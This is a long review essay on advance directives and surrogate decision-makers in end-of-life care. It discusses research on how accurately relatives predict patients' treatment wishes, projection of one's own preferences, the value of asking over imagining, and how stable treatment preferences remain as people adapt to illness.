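Reading a patient's instructions did not help people predict her answers, although they were wrong about 30% of the time and so had room to improve. Some may have relied on their own views about treatment. The patients' answers may also have been inconsistent. If a patient refuses a feeding tube in the directive but accepts one in the questionnaire, a surrogate who reads the directive correctly will make a wrong prediction. The study of 201 elderly people shows how easily a change of wording could produce such a reversal.

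Directives did help emergency doctors who had never met the patients. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a related study in which these doctors predicted more accurately with a patient's directive than without it, while primary care doctors did no better with it. A directive may therefore be most useful to someone who doesn't know the patient. But like the doctors in Akron, the emergency doctors may have learned more about elderly patients in general than about the particular patient.

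In the 2001 trial, Ditto and colleagues found that discussion improved the surrogate's perceived understanding and the pair's comfort when the patient had not previously completed a directive. It did not make the surrogates more accurate, which fits what Batteux and colleagues found among British couples. Fagerlin and Schneider comment that one of the best arguments for a tool meant to enhance people's autonomy is that it "deceives them into confidence".

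### Evidence that conversation helps

Other studies find that surrogates who have talked with the patient do predict better. *More Talk, Less Paper* (Sulmasy and colleagues, 1994) studied 50 pairs of outpatients and surrogates. Clayton and colleagues report that accuracy averaged 67% and that prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase. *The Accuracy of Substituted Judgments in Patients with Terminal Diagnoses* (Sulmasy and colleagues, 1998) found a similar association in 300 pairs. If the patient had spoken in detail about end-of-life care, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high, equivalent to a rise in accuracy from 60% to about 74%.

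But nobody assigned these pairs to talk or not to talk, and families who discuss dying may differ from other families in other ways. In the 1994 study, not going to church was associated with a 34% increase in accuracy, more than the increase for discussion, yet surrogates probably wouldn't predict better if they stopped attending. Churchgoing probably reflects some other difference between the pairs, and discussion could too.

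The much larger survey of American couples also does not support a strong effect. In the 2008 analysis, Moorman found that spouses were less often unsure of the patient's wishes when the patient had discussed them with someone, but no kind of planning reduced the odds of a wrong prediction. Talking may therefore make spouses more willing to answer without making their answers more reliable. In a study that counts "unsure" as a failure, this would look like better accuracy.

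Patients and surrogates also sometimes remember their conversations differently. Clayton and colleagues list a study of 350 pairs by Fried and colleagues, in which the two agreed only about 75% of the time on whether they had taken part in particular planning activities, such as discussing life-sustaining treatment. Studies that ask people whether they have talked will therefore put some pairs in the wrong group, which could hide a real benefit or create a false one.

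Random assignment avoids both problems. In an early experiment, Matheis-Kraft and Roberto (1997) assigned 60 older women and their proxies to two groups. In one group, the woman discussed her values with her proxy present. The proxies then made decisions for ten situations, each with the woman in three mental states. Reviewers disagree about the result. Shalowitz and colleagues treat it as showing lower accuracy after discussion, while Clayton and colleagues write that the proxies who heard the discussion were more accurate.

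The original results don't clearly support either reading. The discussion group had significantly higher agreement in 3 of the 30 combinations of situation and mental state. Matheis-Kraft and Roberto also count 11 in which its percentage agreement was higher. Whether or not these include the first three, the discussion group was ahead in fewer than half. With 30 comparisons, about one would significantly favour discussion by chance alone. Clayton and colleagues, who were interested in dementia, looked only at the results for "permanent confusion", so discussion may have helped more there than in the other two mental states. But a difference in one-third of the results, with 30 pairs in each group, would be weak evidence that discussion works.

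### Longer programmes

Bravo, Arcand and colleagues (2012), in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, think researchers gave up on discussion too early. They point out that the intervention in the 2001 trial was a single short session with no teaching about directives. Patients had to fill in the form whether or not they had thought about their wishes or felt ready to commit to them. Bravo and colleagues favour several sessions with a trained facilitator, and they review the trials that came closest to this.

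The most impressive result is from Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues, who randomly assigned 171 pairs of patients and surrogates to three groups. In one group, the pairs attended two sessions with a nurse, who explained end-of-life decisions and then encouraged them to discuss what the patient would want in different medical situations. These surrogates were 84.5% accurate. Accuracy was between 50% and 58% in the other two groups, where surrogates had either only the patient's completed directive or no help.

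A gain of more than 25 points is far larger than any in the earlier trials, but it may not come entirely from surrogates learning what patients already wanted, because the patients also gave their answers after the sessions. If a wife has no firm view about feeding tubes and she and her husband agree on one in front of the nurse, his prediction will match her answer, even if she might have answered differently a month earlier. The agreement is still valuable if the conversation helped her form a considered view, but less so if she went along with her husband. A measure of agreement can't distinguish these two cases.

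Other facilitated programmes had weaker effects on surrogates. Schwartz and colleagues tested one or two facilitated sessions and found an improvement of 0.43 standard deviations two months later, but with fewer than 30 pairs in each group, the true benefit could be large or zero. Pearlman and colleagues gave about half of 184 American veterans a 52-page planning workbook and half an hour of counselling, while the rest received the hospital's 8-page booklet. Surrogates in the two groups predicted treatment preferences and values about equally well, but those in the programme predicted the patient's personal beliefs more accurately (67% compared with 56%).

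The veterans' doctors and other healthcare providers, however, became more accurate about preferences, values and beliefs. The programme had prompted them to discuss planning with the patient, but had not prompted patients to talk to their surrogates. Providers could also read any directive in the medical record, but a directive alone had not helped primary care doctors in the earlier study, so the conversations may have caused the improvement.

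In a recent nursing home study by Towsley and colleagues, listed by Clayton and colleagues, residents stated their preferences on video. Relatives and staff correctly reported those preferences 58% of the time in one intervention group and 66% in another, compared with 43% in a control group. The study included only 36 residents, but it suggests that people can learn something about a patient's wishes if she tells them directly and specifically.

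In a 2012 paper, Bravo and colleagues described a planned trial of 240 pairs that would also tell surrogates which of their predictions were wrong. This is a promising addition, because a surrogate who feels she understands the patient has little reason to ask more questions until someone shows her a mistake. The paper has no results.

Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues show what a nurse might achieve with time and willing families. Most people who complete a directive get far less help, often from a lawyer or in a few minutes with a doctor, so the 2001 trial by Ditto and colleagues is the better guide for them.

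### Other reasons to have a directive

Supporters of directives reply that, besides predicting treatment choices, a document can reduce the strain on the family. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* describes a review in which at least a third of surrogates suffered stress, guilt or doubt, typically for months and sometimes for years. Surrogates often said that knowing the patient's preference helped. Fagerlin and Schneider acknowledge a study in which living wills reduced distress among families who had withdrawn life support.

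One objection is that the comfort an advance directive gives is hollow if it does not make surrogates more accurate. This is a fair objection if a daughter is told that the document guarantees she will choose what her father would have chosen. It has less force if her father, like many patients, cared mainly that someone he trusted would decide. He might want her to feel at peace with her decision, and the directive could give her that even if it did not improve her prediction.

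A directive can also have legal force that a relative's recollection lacks. Some American states do not allow doctors to end treatment without strong evidence of the patient's wishes. In those states, a son who correctly remembers that his mother never wanted to live on machines may still need a directive she signed to have treatment stopped.

Fagerlin and Schneider would repeal the Patient Self-Determination Act, which by one estimate cost hospitals over $100 million just to implement, and stop urging everyone to write a living will. They would still recommend living wills to some patients, such as those with specific, strong preferences who face an imminent crisis. They think other people who want some control over future decisions should learn about powers of attorney, partly because a surrogate will know more at the time of the decision than the patient could in advance. The surrogate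 will know more about the illness and the available treatments, but not necessarily about what the patient wants, and naming her on a form doesn't improve her 70% accuracy in predicting it.

### Preparing for decisions made at the time

Sudore and Fried accept most of the criticisms of living wills but draw a different conclusion. They think the mistake was asking people to settle treatment decisions in advance, and that planning should instead prepare patients and surrogates to make decisions with doctors when the time comes. Any written directive would then be one piece of information among several.

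They propose that doctors start by helping the patient choose a surrogate and confirming that this person is willing. Over several visits, the doctor then asks about the patient's experiences of illness, including what the patient hoped for and feared, and whether any condition would be worse than death. The questions concern outcomes because patients usually care more about how they will live after a treatment than about the treatment itself. A surrogate who knows that a patient could not bear to lose the ability to recognise her family can use this to decide about a ventilator, a feeding tube or a treatment nobody has mentioned. Asking again after a hospital stay also shows whether the patient has adapted to a condition that once seemed intolerable.

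The last part of their proposal is to agree on how much leeway the surrogate has to depart from what the patient has said. For example, a patient may want to die at home, but the family may be unable to manage the pain there. Surrogates in this position often feel guilty if the patient never gave them permission to choose otherwise. Sudore and Fried suggest that doctors raise this possibility in advance and ask the patient whether the surrogate may work with the doctors to make the best decision they can.

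They don't claim to have shown that this leads to better decisions, and leave that question for later research. It also might not raise accuracy as researchers usually measure it, because a surrogate with leeway may knowingly choose something other than what the patient said. Their approach also depends on whether surrogates can work out specific choices from general values, but in the 2001 trial, surrogates who read a values directive did no better than those who read nothing.

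Sudore and Fried do allow for firm instructions, and suggest asking patients whether there are any decisions their loved ones should never change. The answer could be especially useful for a patient whose wishes are unusual, since a surrogate or doctor who assumed she wanted what most people want would be wrong.

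## How people use their own preferences to guess another's

In the 2001 trial of advance directives, surrogates who misjudged a patient's wishes despite having read her instructions may have relied partly on their own preferences. A son who doesn't know whether his mother would want a ventilator usually has some idea whether he would want one, and he may use that as a guide.

Projection means using one's own preference as evidence of another person's. According to *Support Models of Social Projection* (2016), preferring an option makes people think it is more popular. Ross, Greene and House, in *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), found this in four studies, some with imagined choices and some with real ones. People thought their own response was relatively common and that a different response revealed more about the person who gave it. A son who would accept a ventilator might therefore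 see refusal as unusual and expect his mother to have given some sign if she would want to refuse one.

### Projection, stereotypes and memory

The son could also rely on a stereotype, a general belief about a group his mother belongs to, such as women in their seventies or regular churchgoers. The majority guess is the simplest stereotype because the group is everyone. Or he could recall a fact about her, such as her remark about machines after she visited a friend in intensive care. Either method, or relying on his own preference, may lead him to predict that she would refuse, so we can't tell from a correct prediction which one he used.

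People can also combine the methods. A fact about someone often reveals only part of their preference, and people can use projection to guess the rest. *Conditional Projection*, by Orhun and Urminsky, gives the example of a voter whose colleague supports John McCain against Barack Obama. She knows which candidate he prefers, but not whether he strongly dislikes Obama or quite likes him, and her own opinion of the candidates may affect her guess. Similarly, the mother's remark suggests that she would refuse to live on a ventilator permanently, but her son still has to judge whether she would accept one for a week.

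In families, projection is particularly hard to separate from knowledge. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* raises the possibility that surrogates predict from a shared background rather than from what they know about the patient. A daughter who grew up in her father's church may predict his choice from what the church teaches, or from her own preference, which that teaching also shaped.

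### Evidence that surrogates project

*Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin and colleagues, 2001) is the main medical study. In it, 60 college students predicted whether a parent would want life-sustaining treatment in imagined illnesses, and the chosen surrogates of 361 elderly outpatients did the same for the patients. Both groups also said what they would want for themselves. Their predictions resembled their own wishes more closely than those of the parent or patient.

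When there are only two answers, a surrogate can err by giving her own preference when the patient's is different, or by departing from her own preference when the patient shares it. Fagerlin and colleagues found that most errors came from surrogates giving their own preference. However, predictions that matched the surrogate's own preference were right more often than predictions that departed from it.

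Surrogates who predicted something other than their own preference presumably had some reason, such as a remark they remembered or a belief about older people. If these reasons had been reliable, their predictions should have been very accurate. Part of the difference in accuracy may arise because most people hold popular preferences, so a surrogate who predicts her own preference will usually predict the popular answer too.

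Moorman and colleagues found that married people also attribute their own preferences to their spouse. The pattern was similar for husbands and wives, and it hardly changed if the couple had discussed end-of-life care or if the patient had formally appointed the spouse as surrogate. Some people are aware of doing this. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, partners said that when they were uncertain, they drew on past experience and decided as they would for themselves.

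A wife who predicts that her husband shares her preference may be projecting, or she may know him well and agree with him. A stronger test of projection is to change how the predictor values the options and see whether the prediction changes too. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026), in *Deciding to simulate*, did this in online experiments in which people chose between a small certain gain and a gamble on a larger one. One group began with gambles that mostly had a good chance of winning, and the other with gambles that mostly had a poor chance. A gamble with a middling chance of winning should then look worse to the first group than to the second.

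In one experiment, 266 people started with either poor or good gambles, then predicted how an average person would respond to a more balanced set. Those who started with poor gambles predicted more frequent gambling than those who started with good ones. Both groups had the same information about the average person, so the difference probably came from how they themselves now valued the gambles. Temporary bodily states, such as tiredness, can affect predictions about other people in a similar way.

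In a further experiment, 199 people read descriptions of a cautious person and a risk-taker and predicted the choices of both. Participants' earlier gambles affected their predictions for the cautious person but not for the risk-taker. Their own willingness to gamble also correlated with their predictions for the cautious person (0.42 and 0.29 in the two groups), but barely with those for the risk-taker (0.09 and 0.01). Most participants were cautious, but Stuchlý and colleagues did not find that similarity fully explained the difference. They suggest that participants may have found the risk-taker harder to imagine. People may therefore stop projecting when they know someone is very different from them. But the people described were invented, so there were no real choices to compare the predictions with, and the experiments can't show whether projection made the predictions more or less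 accurate.

### When projection improves a prediction

Relying more on one's own preferences can make predictions of another person's more accurate, although the phrase "false consensus" suggests that projection is a mistake. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, questioned the standard assumption that people rely too heavily on their own attitudes when they predict others'. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, recount one of his experiments, in which married people would have predicted their spouse's preferences more accurately if they had simply given their own answer every time. Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale (1986) had proposed that spouses start from their own preference and then adjust for how they think their partner differs. Unreliable adjustments can make a prediction less accurate than the starting point.

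A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when projection helps. Suppose that a share p of people want a treatment, where p is at least half, and that the same share of proxies would want it for themselves. Let r be the correlation between a proxy's own preference and the preference of the person they represent. It is 0 if proxies resemble the person no more than a stranger would, and 1 if the two always have the same preference.

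A proxy who always projects is right if both people want the treatment or both would refuse it. The probability of this is:

accuracy of projection = p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)r

If 60% of people want the treatment and the correlation between the guesser's preference and the other person's is 0.3, assuming that the other person shares the guesser's preference is right 66% of the time (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.144), compared with 60% for always guessing the majority preference.

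| Share who want treatment (majority guess) | Projection, r = 0 | Projection, r = 0.3 | Projection, r = 0.5 | Correlation needed to beat the majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 66% | 76% | 0.17 |
| 70% | 58% | 71% | 79% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 68% | 78% | 84% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 82% | 87% | 91% | 0.44 |

Projection beats the majority guess when r is greater than 1 − 1/(2p). The two methods differ only for proxies who would refuse the treatment themselves, since a proxy who wants it will predict "yes" either way. A proxy who would refuse should project only if more than half of the people with such proxies would also refuse. In the model, that share is (1 − p) + pr. If r is 0.3 and 60% of people want the treatment, the share is 58%, so projecting is the better choice. If 90% want it, the share falls to 37%, and the proxy should predict that the other person would accept.

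The clot-dissolving drug in the Michigan stroke study is an extreme case. Because 97.5% of patients wanted it, projection would beat the majority guess only if the correlation between surrogates' and patients' answers exceeded 0.49, and it was only 0.18.

However, the majority guess is wrong about every patient in the minority. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients want the treatment and r is 0.3. Projection would correctly identify 37 of the 100 who would refuse, but would wrongly predict refusal for 63 who want the treatment. The majority guess makes fewer errors overall, but someone who thinks giving unwanted treatment is much worse than withholding wanted treatment might still prefer projection.

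If a proxy also doesn't know what most people want, their own preference is some evidence of it. Krueger and Clement (1994) explain that people are more likely to hold popular attitudes than unpopular ones, so those who assume that others agree with them tend to estimate popularity more accurately than those who don't. If 70% of people want a treatment and everyone assumes that most people share their view, 70% will be right. But a proxy who learns from a survey that 90% of patients want a treatment has much better evidence than one person's opinion, and should no longer rely on projection to work out what most people want.

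The model also assumes that proxies and patients want the treatment equally often. In the Japanese study by Hara and colleagues, however, 55% of family members but only 30% of patients favoured treatment until satisfied. At those rates, and with a correlation of 0.3 between their wishes, relatives who went by their own wishes would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 70% for always predicting refusal. Asking a second relative might not help much, because relatives may share the same bias.

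The way a question presents the options may affect how much people project. *Support Models of Social Projection* gives two reasons why people overestimate the popularity of what they like. They think of more evidence for it, and they give too little weight to less-liked options when a description groups those options together. In its experiments, people projected substantially less when the description listed the less-liked options separately. If the same applies to treatment choices, a doctor asking relatives what a patient would want might describe each alternative to a ventilator, such as comfort care in hospital or hospice care at home, rather than asking whether the patient would want a ventilator "or not". This could be most useful when relatives and patients tend to want different things.

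### Predicting for someone and choosing for them

A surrogate can correctly predict what another person would choose and still choose something else for them. Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich tested this in experiments presented on a 2020 poster, *Predicting and choosing for others*, and published in 2022. Participants chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 50–50 chance of $10. They made 180 such choices for themselves. They also observed 15 choices by each of six other people, then predicted 15 more choices by each.

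In the first experiment, 42 participants predicted the choices of six computer algorithms with different attitudes to risk, with 82% accuracy. In the second, 162 participants did the task for people who had taken part earlier. Chicago Booth Review's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* (2023) reports that they predicted the other person's choices correctly about 80% of the time. When they chose on that person's behalf, only 76% of their choices matched what the person wanted.

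Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points when participants chose for recipients instead of predicting their choices, but participants adapted much less to each recipient's attitude to risk. Smith and Krajbich estimated that attitude from the recipient's own choices and compared it with the attitude implied by what the participant predicted or chose for them. A slope of 1 would mean that participants adapted fully to each recipient. The slope was about 0.8 when they predicted, but only 0.27 when they chose. Participants could tell cautious people from risk-takers, but treated them much more alike when choosing for them. Accuracy may have fallen so little because many of the gambles had an option that suited nearly everyone.

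Participants' own preferences explain part of this. When choosing, they did worse for recipients whose attitude to risk differed from their own, but their predictions for those recipients were not reliably worse. Smith and Krajbich also tracked the mouse cursor as participants answered. Their own preferences affected the cursor's path earlier when they were choosing than when they were predicting. They often moved towards the option they wanted for themselves before correcting course. According to Chicago Booth Review, participants also tended to choose the option they thought would earn the recipient the most.

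People do not simply choose for others what they would choose for themselves. *Do we make decisions for other people based on our predictions* describes three experiments on medical and financial risks. Participants' predictions of what another person wanted helped to explain their choices for that person, but the choices differed from the predictions on average. Participants who took high risks for themselves seemed unwilling to take them for someone else. A surrogate's choice may therefore reflect a prediction of what the other person wants, the surrogate's own preference, and extra caution with someone else's life or money.

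A doctor who asks a son "What do you want us to do?" could leave more room for his own preference than one who asks him to predict, "What would your mother choose?" We can't use the 80% accuracy in these experiments to estimate how well he would predict her choice, because he has probably never seen her choose between life-sustaining treatments, let alone 15 times.

### Does closeness help?

Someone who has lived with another person for decades should know many facts about them and have less need to project. Eyal and colleagues tested how much this helps by studying couples who had been together for 11 years on average. Each person predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly their partner would agree with 21 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". They also made predictions for a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple.

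People who received no special instructions exactly predicted, on average, 4.6 of their partner's 21 answers and 3.4 of a stranger's. Choosing at random would have given 3. They thought they had predicted 13.4 of their partner's answers and 8.3 of the stranger's. Knowing someone for years added about one correct answer, but people thought it had added about five. An exact match on a seven-point scale is a demanding test, and partners did know something useful about each other. The average correlation between predictions and real answers was 0.33 for partners, compared with 0.07 for strangers.

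Swann and Gill (1997) found that longer and more involved relationships made people more confident about their partner but not correspondingly more accurate. Lerouge and Warlop (2006), who studied predictions of a partner's taste in products, argued that familiarity can even hinder prediction, because people rely on the picture they already have of their partner and make less use of new information. A wife who is sure she knows her husband's views may not notice when he says something that doesn't fit them.

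Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2011) found that older couples who had been married for decades predicted each other's preferences less accurately than young couples who had been together for a much shorter time. This counts against the idea that accuracy keeps growing the longer a couple stays together. The study can't show that staying together makes people worse at predicting, because the two groups also differed in age.

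Closeness can also raise accuracy without any knowledge of the other person. Spouses often have similar backgrounds and circumstances, so their preferences may be more closely correlated than those of strangers. In the model, if 60% of people want a treatment, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the accuracy of projection from 57% to 71%. A husband could predict his wife's preferences much better than a stranger could, just by answering for himself. Studies that compare spouses with strangers would need to account for this similarity before using the difference in accuracy to measure how well spouses know each other.

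### Imagining another person's view and asking about it

People often advise a surrogate to imagine herself in the patient's position. Eyal and colleagues asked 336 online workers whether this perspective taking would make people more accurate on various tests, and 68% expected it would. They then ran 24 experiments comparing people who received this instruction with people who did not.

The first 15 experiments, with 1,103 people in the two conditions, mostly tested whether someone could read a stranger's emotions from a face or posture, spot a fake smile or detect a lie. Those who tried to take the other person's perspective worked more slowly and reported trying harder to do so, but were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the other nine experiments, 825 people mostly predicted the tastes or opinions of partners or of strangers they had just met. Perspective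 taking slightly increased their average error and barely changed the number of exact matches.

Individual experiments gave mixed results. In one, people who imagined themselves as their partner predicted 6.0 of 21 opinions exactly, compared with 4.9 for those who did not. In a later experiment with the same kind of statements, those who imagined themselves as their partner predicted 4.0 exactly, compared with 4.6 for those who did not. The earlier result alone might have led a researcher to recommend perspective taking to surrogates.

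Eyal and colleagues argue that perspective taking can make people less self-centred without giving them any new information about the other person. This helps when one's own view is clearly the wrong guide. In one of their tasks, a girl leaves her violin in a blue container, and while she is out her sister moves it to a red one. Participants who took the girl's perspective were less likely to predict that she would look in the red container. But if two people mostly agree, relying less on one's own view can introduce errors. Earlier research found that perspective taking also made young people rely less on stereotypes of the elderly, but stereotypes about age are fairly accurate, so this could make their predictions worse.

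In a final experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest first spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The researchers separated the couples before the predictions began.

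| Strategy | Exact matches (out of 20) | Average error (scale points) | Matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 4.9 | 1.46 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 1.71 | 13.5 |
| Asking about even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 1.15 | 14.5 |
| Asking about odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 1.21 | 13.5 |
| Asking about all statements | 8.6 | 0.88 | 14.8 |

When predictors asked their partners about every statement, exact matches between predictions and the partners' ratings rose from about 25% to 43%. Partners answered in words, so predictors still had to judge whether "I mostly agree" meant a 1 or a 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Imagining the partner's day significantly increased the average error.

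Predictors who asked about half of the statements improved on that half, but on the rest they did no better than people who had asked nothing. Eyal and colleagues point out that the statements came from a questionnaire whose items are largely unrelated, so knowing one answer helped little in predicting another. Treatment preferences may be more closely connected. A patient who refuses a ventilator in advanced dementia may well refuse a feeding tube too, so a surrogate who asks about one could learn something about the other.

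Asking worked much better here than discussing a directive did in the 2001 trial. This may be partly because the couples discussed the same statements they were tested on and made their predictions almost immediately. They may have remembered individual answers without understanding their partner any better in general. A surrogate usually has to apply an old conversation to a situation that nobody described at the time. The study also had only about 21 couples in each group, and no direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Still, getting an answer to the specific question improved predictions far more than five minutes of careful imagining, and it took little effort.

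The experiment also shows why projection is hard to measure just by looking at how closely people's predictions match their own opinions. The average correlation between the two was 0.53 among people who had asked about every statement and 0.35 among those who could use any strategy. Asking had probably revealed real agreement between the partners, but a researcher who looked only at the correlation would have concluded that asking made people project more.

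Predictors judged their own accuracy poorly. On average, they got 6.2 answers exactly right but thought they had got 13.7. Those who had asked about every statement were no more confident than those in the other groups. Epley and Eyal, in *Through a looking glass darkly* (2019), conclude from a wider review that asking is the most generally effective way to understand another person, but that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method. A surrogate who has imagined the patient's point of view may therefore feel as sure as one who has asked.

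## How well people predict their own later preferences

Asking a patient what she would want in a future illness works better than having her surrogate guess, but her answer is also a prediction, because she may never have experienced that state. Anyone who writes an advance directive makes the same kind of prediction.

It is easy to confuse three abilities: giving the same answer when asked again a year later, predicting how an illness would feel, and predicting what one would choose once ill. Suppose a healthy woman says twice, a year apart, that she would refuse a ventilator if she were paralysed. Her answer is stable, but both times she was imagining paralysis and could have been wrong about it. She could also correctly predict that she would become fairly content and still refuse, because she doesn't want to depend on a machine.

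### Giving the same answer twice

Retest agreement is the share of questions a person answers the same way when asked again later. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to measure stability. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

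The reviews differ less than these summaries suggest. In the other 15 studies in the newer review, most patients did not change their preferences, and a study in which a quarter of patients did would fit both conclusions. Murali and colleagues also used rules that tend to raise the measured rate of change. They counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any time, and they used the highest figure when a study reported several. Auriemma and colleagues included some studies that counted answers instead of people, so a patient who changed one answer in ten would count as 90% stable.

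### One in five after a month, one in seven after 18 months

*The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2019) followed 104 American patients whose oncologists expected them to live six months or less. The patients said whether they would prefer treatment that extended life as much as possible, even with more pain, or care that relieved pain as much as possible, even if they died sooner. They answered once after discussing their latest scan results and then monthly for up to three months. After one month, 81% gave the same answer, and 68% never changed their answer during the follow-up.

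In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada, Spain, decided whether they would accept treatment in six illness scenarios. When they answered again 18 months later, 86% had not changed their preferences. The older people seem to have changed less in 18 months than the cancer patients did in one.

Part of the difference comes from how often the researchers asked. A patient who answers four times has three chances to change, and changing back doesn't make her count as stable again. Only 44 of the 104 cancer patients gave all four answers, and those who left early counted as stable if they had not yet changed. If 19% of the patients had changed each month, regardless of their earlier answers, about 64% would have counted as stable, close to the actual 68%. If everyone had stayed for three months, the same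 monthly rate would have left about 53% stable, compared with 81% after one month.

Murali and colleagues found the same effect in the 15 studies they rated as good, where each additional assessment was associated with a seven-percentage-point rise in the share of patients who changed their preferences. The length of follow-up had no clear association with that share. They cite one study that measured terminally ill patients' will to live every 12 hours and found that it fluctuated. They contrast it with a study that asked about goals only twice in six years, in which fewer than a quarter of participants changed theirs.

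How researchers score change can matter even more. With six scenarios, as in Granada, they can count a person as changed if any answer changes, or they can count each answer separately. If each answer had an 86% chance of staying the same, independently of the others, only about 40% of people would keep all six.

In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) asked 82 frail older people in London up to three times over six months to rate the importance of six concerns, such as staying independent and living longer, and to say which mattered most. Depending on the concern, between 61% and 86% of people kept their rating within one point on a five-point scale, but 82% changed which concern they put first. Someone who cares about comfort and independence almost equally can change which one they put first after a very small change in how they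 feel about either.

| Who answered | When | What counted as unchanged | Share unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with advanced cancer | Twice, a month apart | Same choice between longer life and comfort | 81% |
| The same patients | Two to four times in up to three months | Same choice every time | 68% |
| Older people in Granada | Twice, 18 months apart | Same preferences about treatment in imagined illnesses | 86% |
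| Frail older people in London | Two or three times in up to six months | Importance rating within one point | 61–86% |
| The same people | Two or three times in up to six months | Same concern ranked first every time | 18% |

Health at the start of a study also affects how stable preferences are, but not always in the same direction. Auriemma and colleagues found that hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients generally had more stable preferences than older adults without serious illness, the opposite of what the cancer and Granada results suggest. People who are already ill may have thought harder about treatment, but they also receive more news that could change their minds. Half the patients in the cancer study did not describe themselves as terminally ill. Of these, 29% changed their answer within a month, compared with 12.5% of the patients who did describe themselves that way.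 In Granada, the people whose preferences changed were more likely to have developed further illnesses or lost a relative.

Auriemma and colleagues also found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than acceptances. Physician's Weekly reports that in an American survey, most older people who would have refused life-prolonging treatment in 2012 gave the same answer in 2018 (92% for severe disability and 86% for severe pain). This stability may partly reflect how common refusal is, since even if people's answers in the two years were unrelated, they would repeat a common choice more often than a rare one.

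Written instructions may change less often than opinions because revising a document takes effort. In *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) studied 5,646 older Americans who reported whether their living wills limited treatment. Over eight years, 700 of them (12%) switched between limiting treatment and not limiting it. Others may have changed their minds without revising their living wills.

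### Foreseeing how an illness will feel

A person could give the same answer for twenty years about what she would want if she were ill and still be mistaken about what the illness would be like. One possible reason is an empathy gap, in which people misjudge what they or others would want in a bodily or emotional state that they are not in now. A man who is breathing comfortably may not foresee how badly he would want a ventilator while gasping. A frightened patient may also be unable to imagine what she will want once she is calm.

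Another reason is that people neglect adaptation. *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) defines this as a reduction in the emotional intensity of good or bad circumstances. Someone who imagines losing the use of his legs may picture the first week and forget that the tenth year will feel different.

Healthy people expect serious illness to be worse than patients say it is. In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested whether patients exaggerate their well-being. The researchers recruited 49 hemodialysis patients, who needed a machine to clean their blood three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld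 computer that beeped at random times during the day, and they rated their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person gave about 40 ratings, which depended little on memory because they described current mood.

The dialysis patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy group's was 0.83, where scores above zero mean feeling good on balance and scores below zero mean feeling bad. The study was too small to rule out a real difference of up to about 0.3. But when the healthy participants imagined having been on dialysis for at least a year, they predicted an average mood of −0.38, more than a full point below their estimate of their own typical mood.

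The patients didn't understand their own adaptation either. They thought their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, well above what the healthy people reported. People who live with an illness may therefore know what it is like but not how much they have adapted to it.

These results compare one group's forecasts with another group's experience. Riis and colleagues did not track the same people from good health into dialysis, and all the patients had been on it for at least three months, so nobody observed them adapting. People who had died or given up dialysis could not take part. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to join, although those who declined reported a similar average mood on a questionnaire.

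In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues observed adaptation in patients who had recently had surgery that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. The opening was permanent for some patients and potentially reversible for others. Over six months, quality-of-life ratings on a ten-point scale rose from 5.6 to 6.9 among people with a permanent opening and fell from 5.8 to 5.3 among those with a reversible one. Only 33 patients gave both first and last ratings, and the groups had somewhat different illnesses. Still, the results suggest that expecting to recover can make it harder to adapt, so we can't correct people's gloomy forecasts by adding the same amount to each.

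### Do patients use the scale differently?

A patient and a healthy person who both call their mood "slightly pleasant" may not feel the same, because the patient may have lowered their standards. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of someone who rated their chronic pain at 7 out of 10 and then, after passing a kidney stone, rated the same pain at 5. Researchers call this scale recalibration. It is hard to detect because, as *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out, there is no external standard for checking people's reports of their own lives.

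Recalibration could explain the whole gap on dialysis only if patients called moods pleasant that healthy people would call unpleasant. Riis and colleagues doubt that they do, partly because earlier research found a larger gap between patients and healthy people when the points on the scale were defined more clearly.

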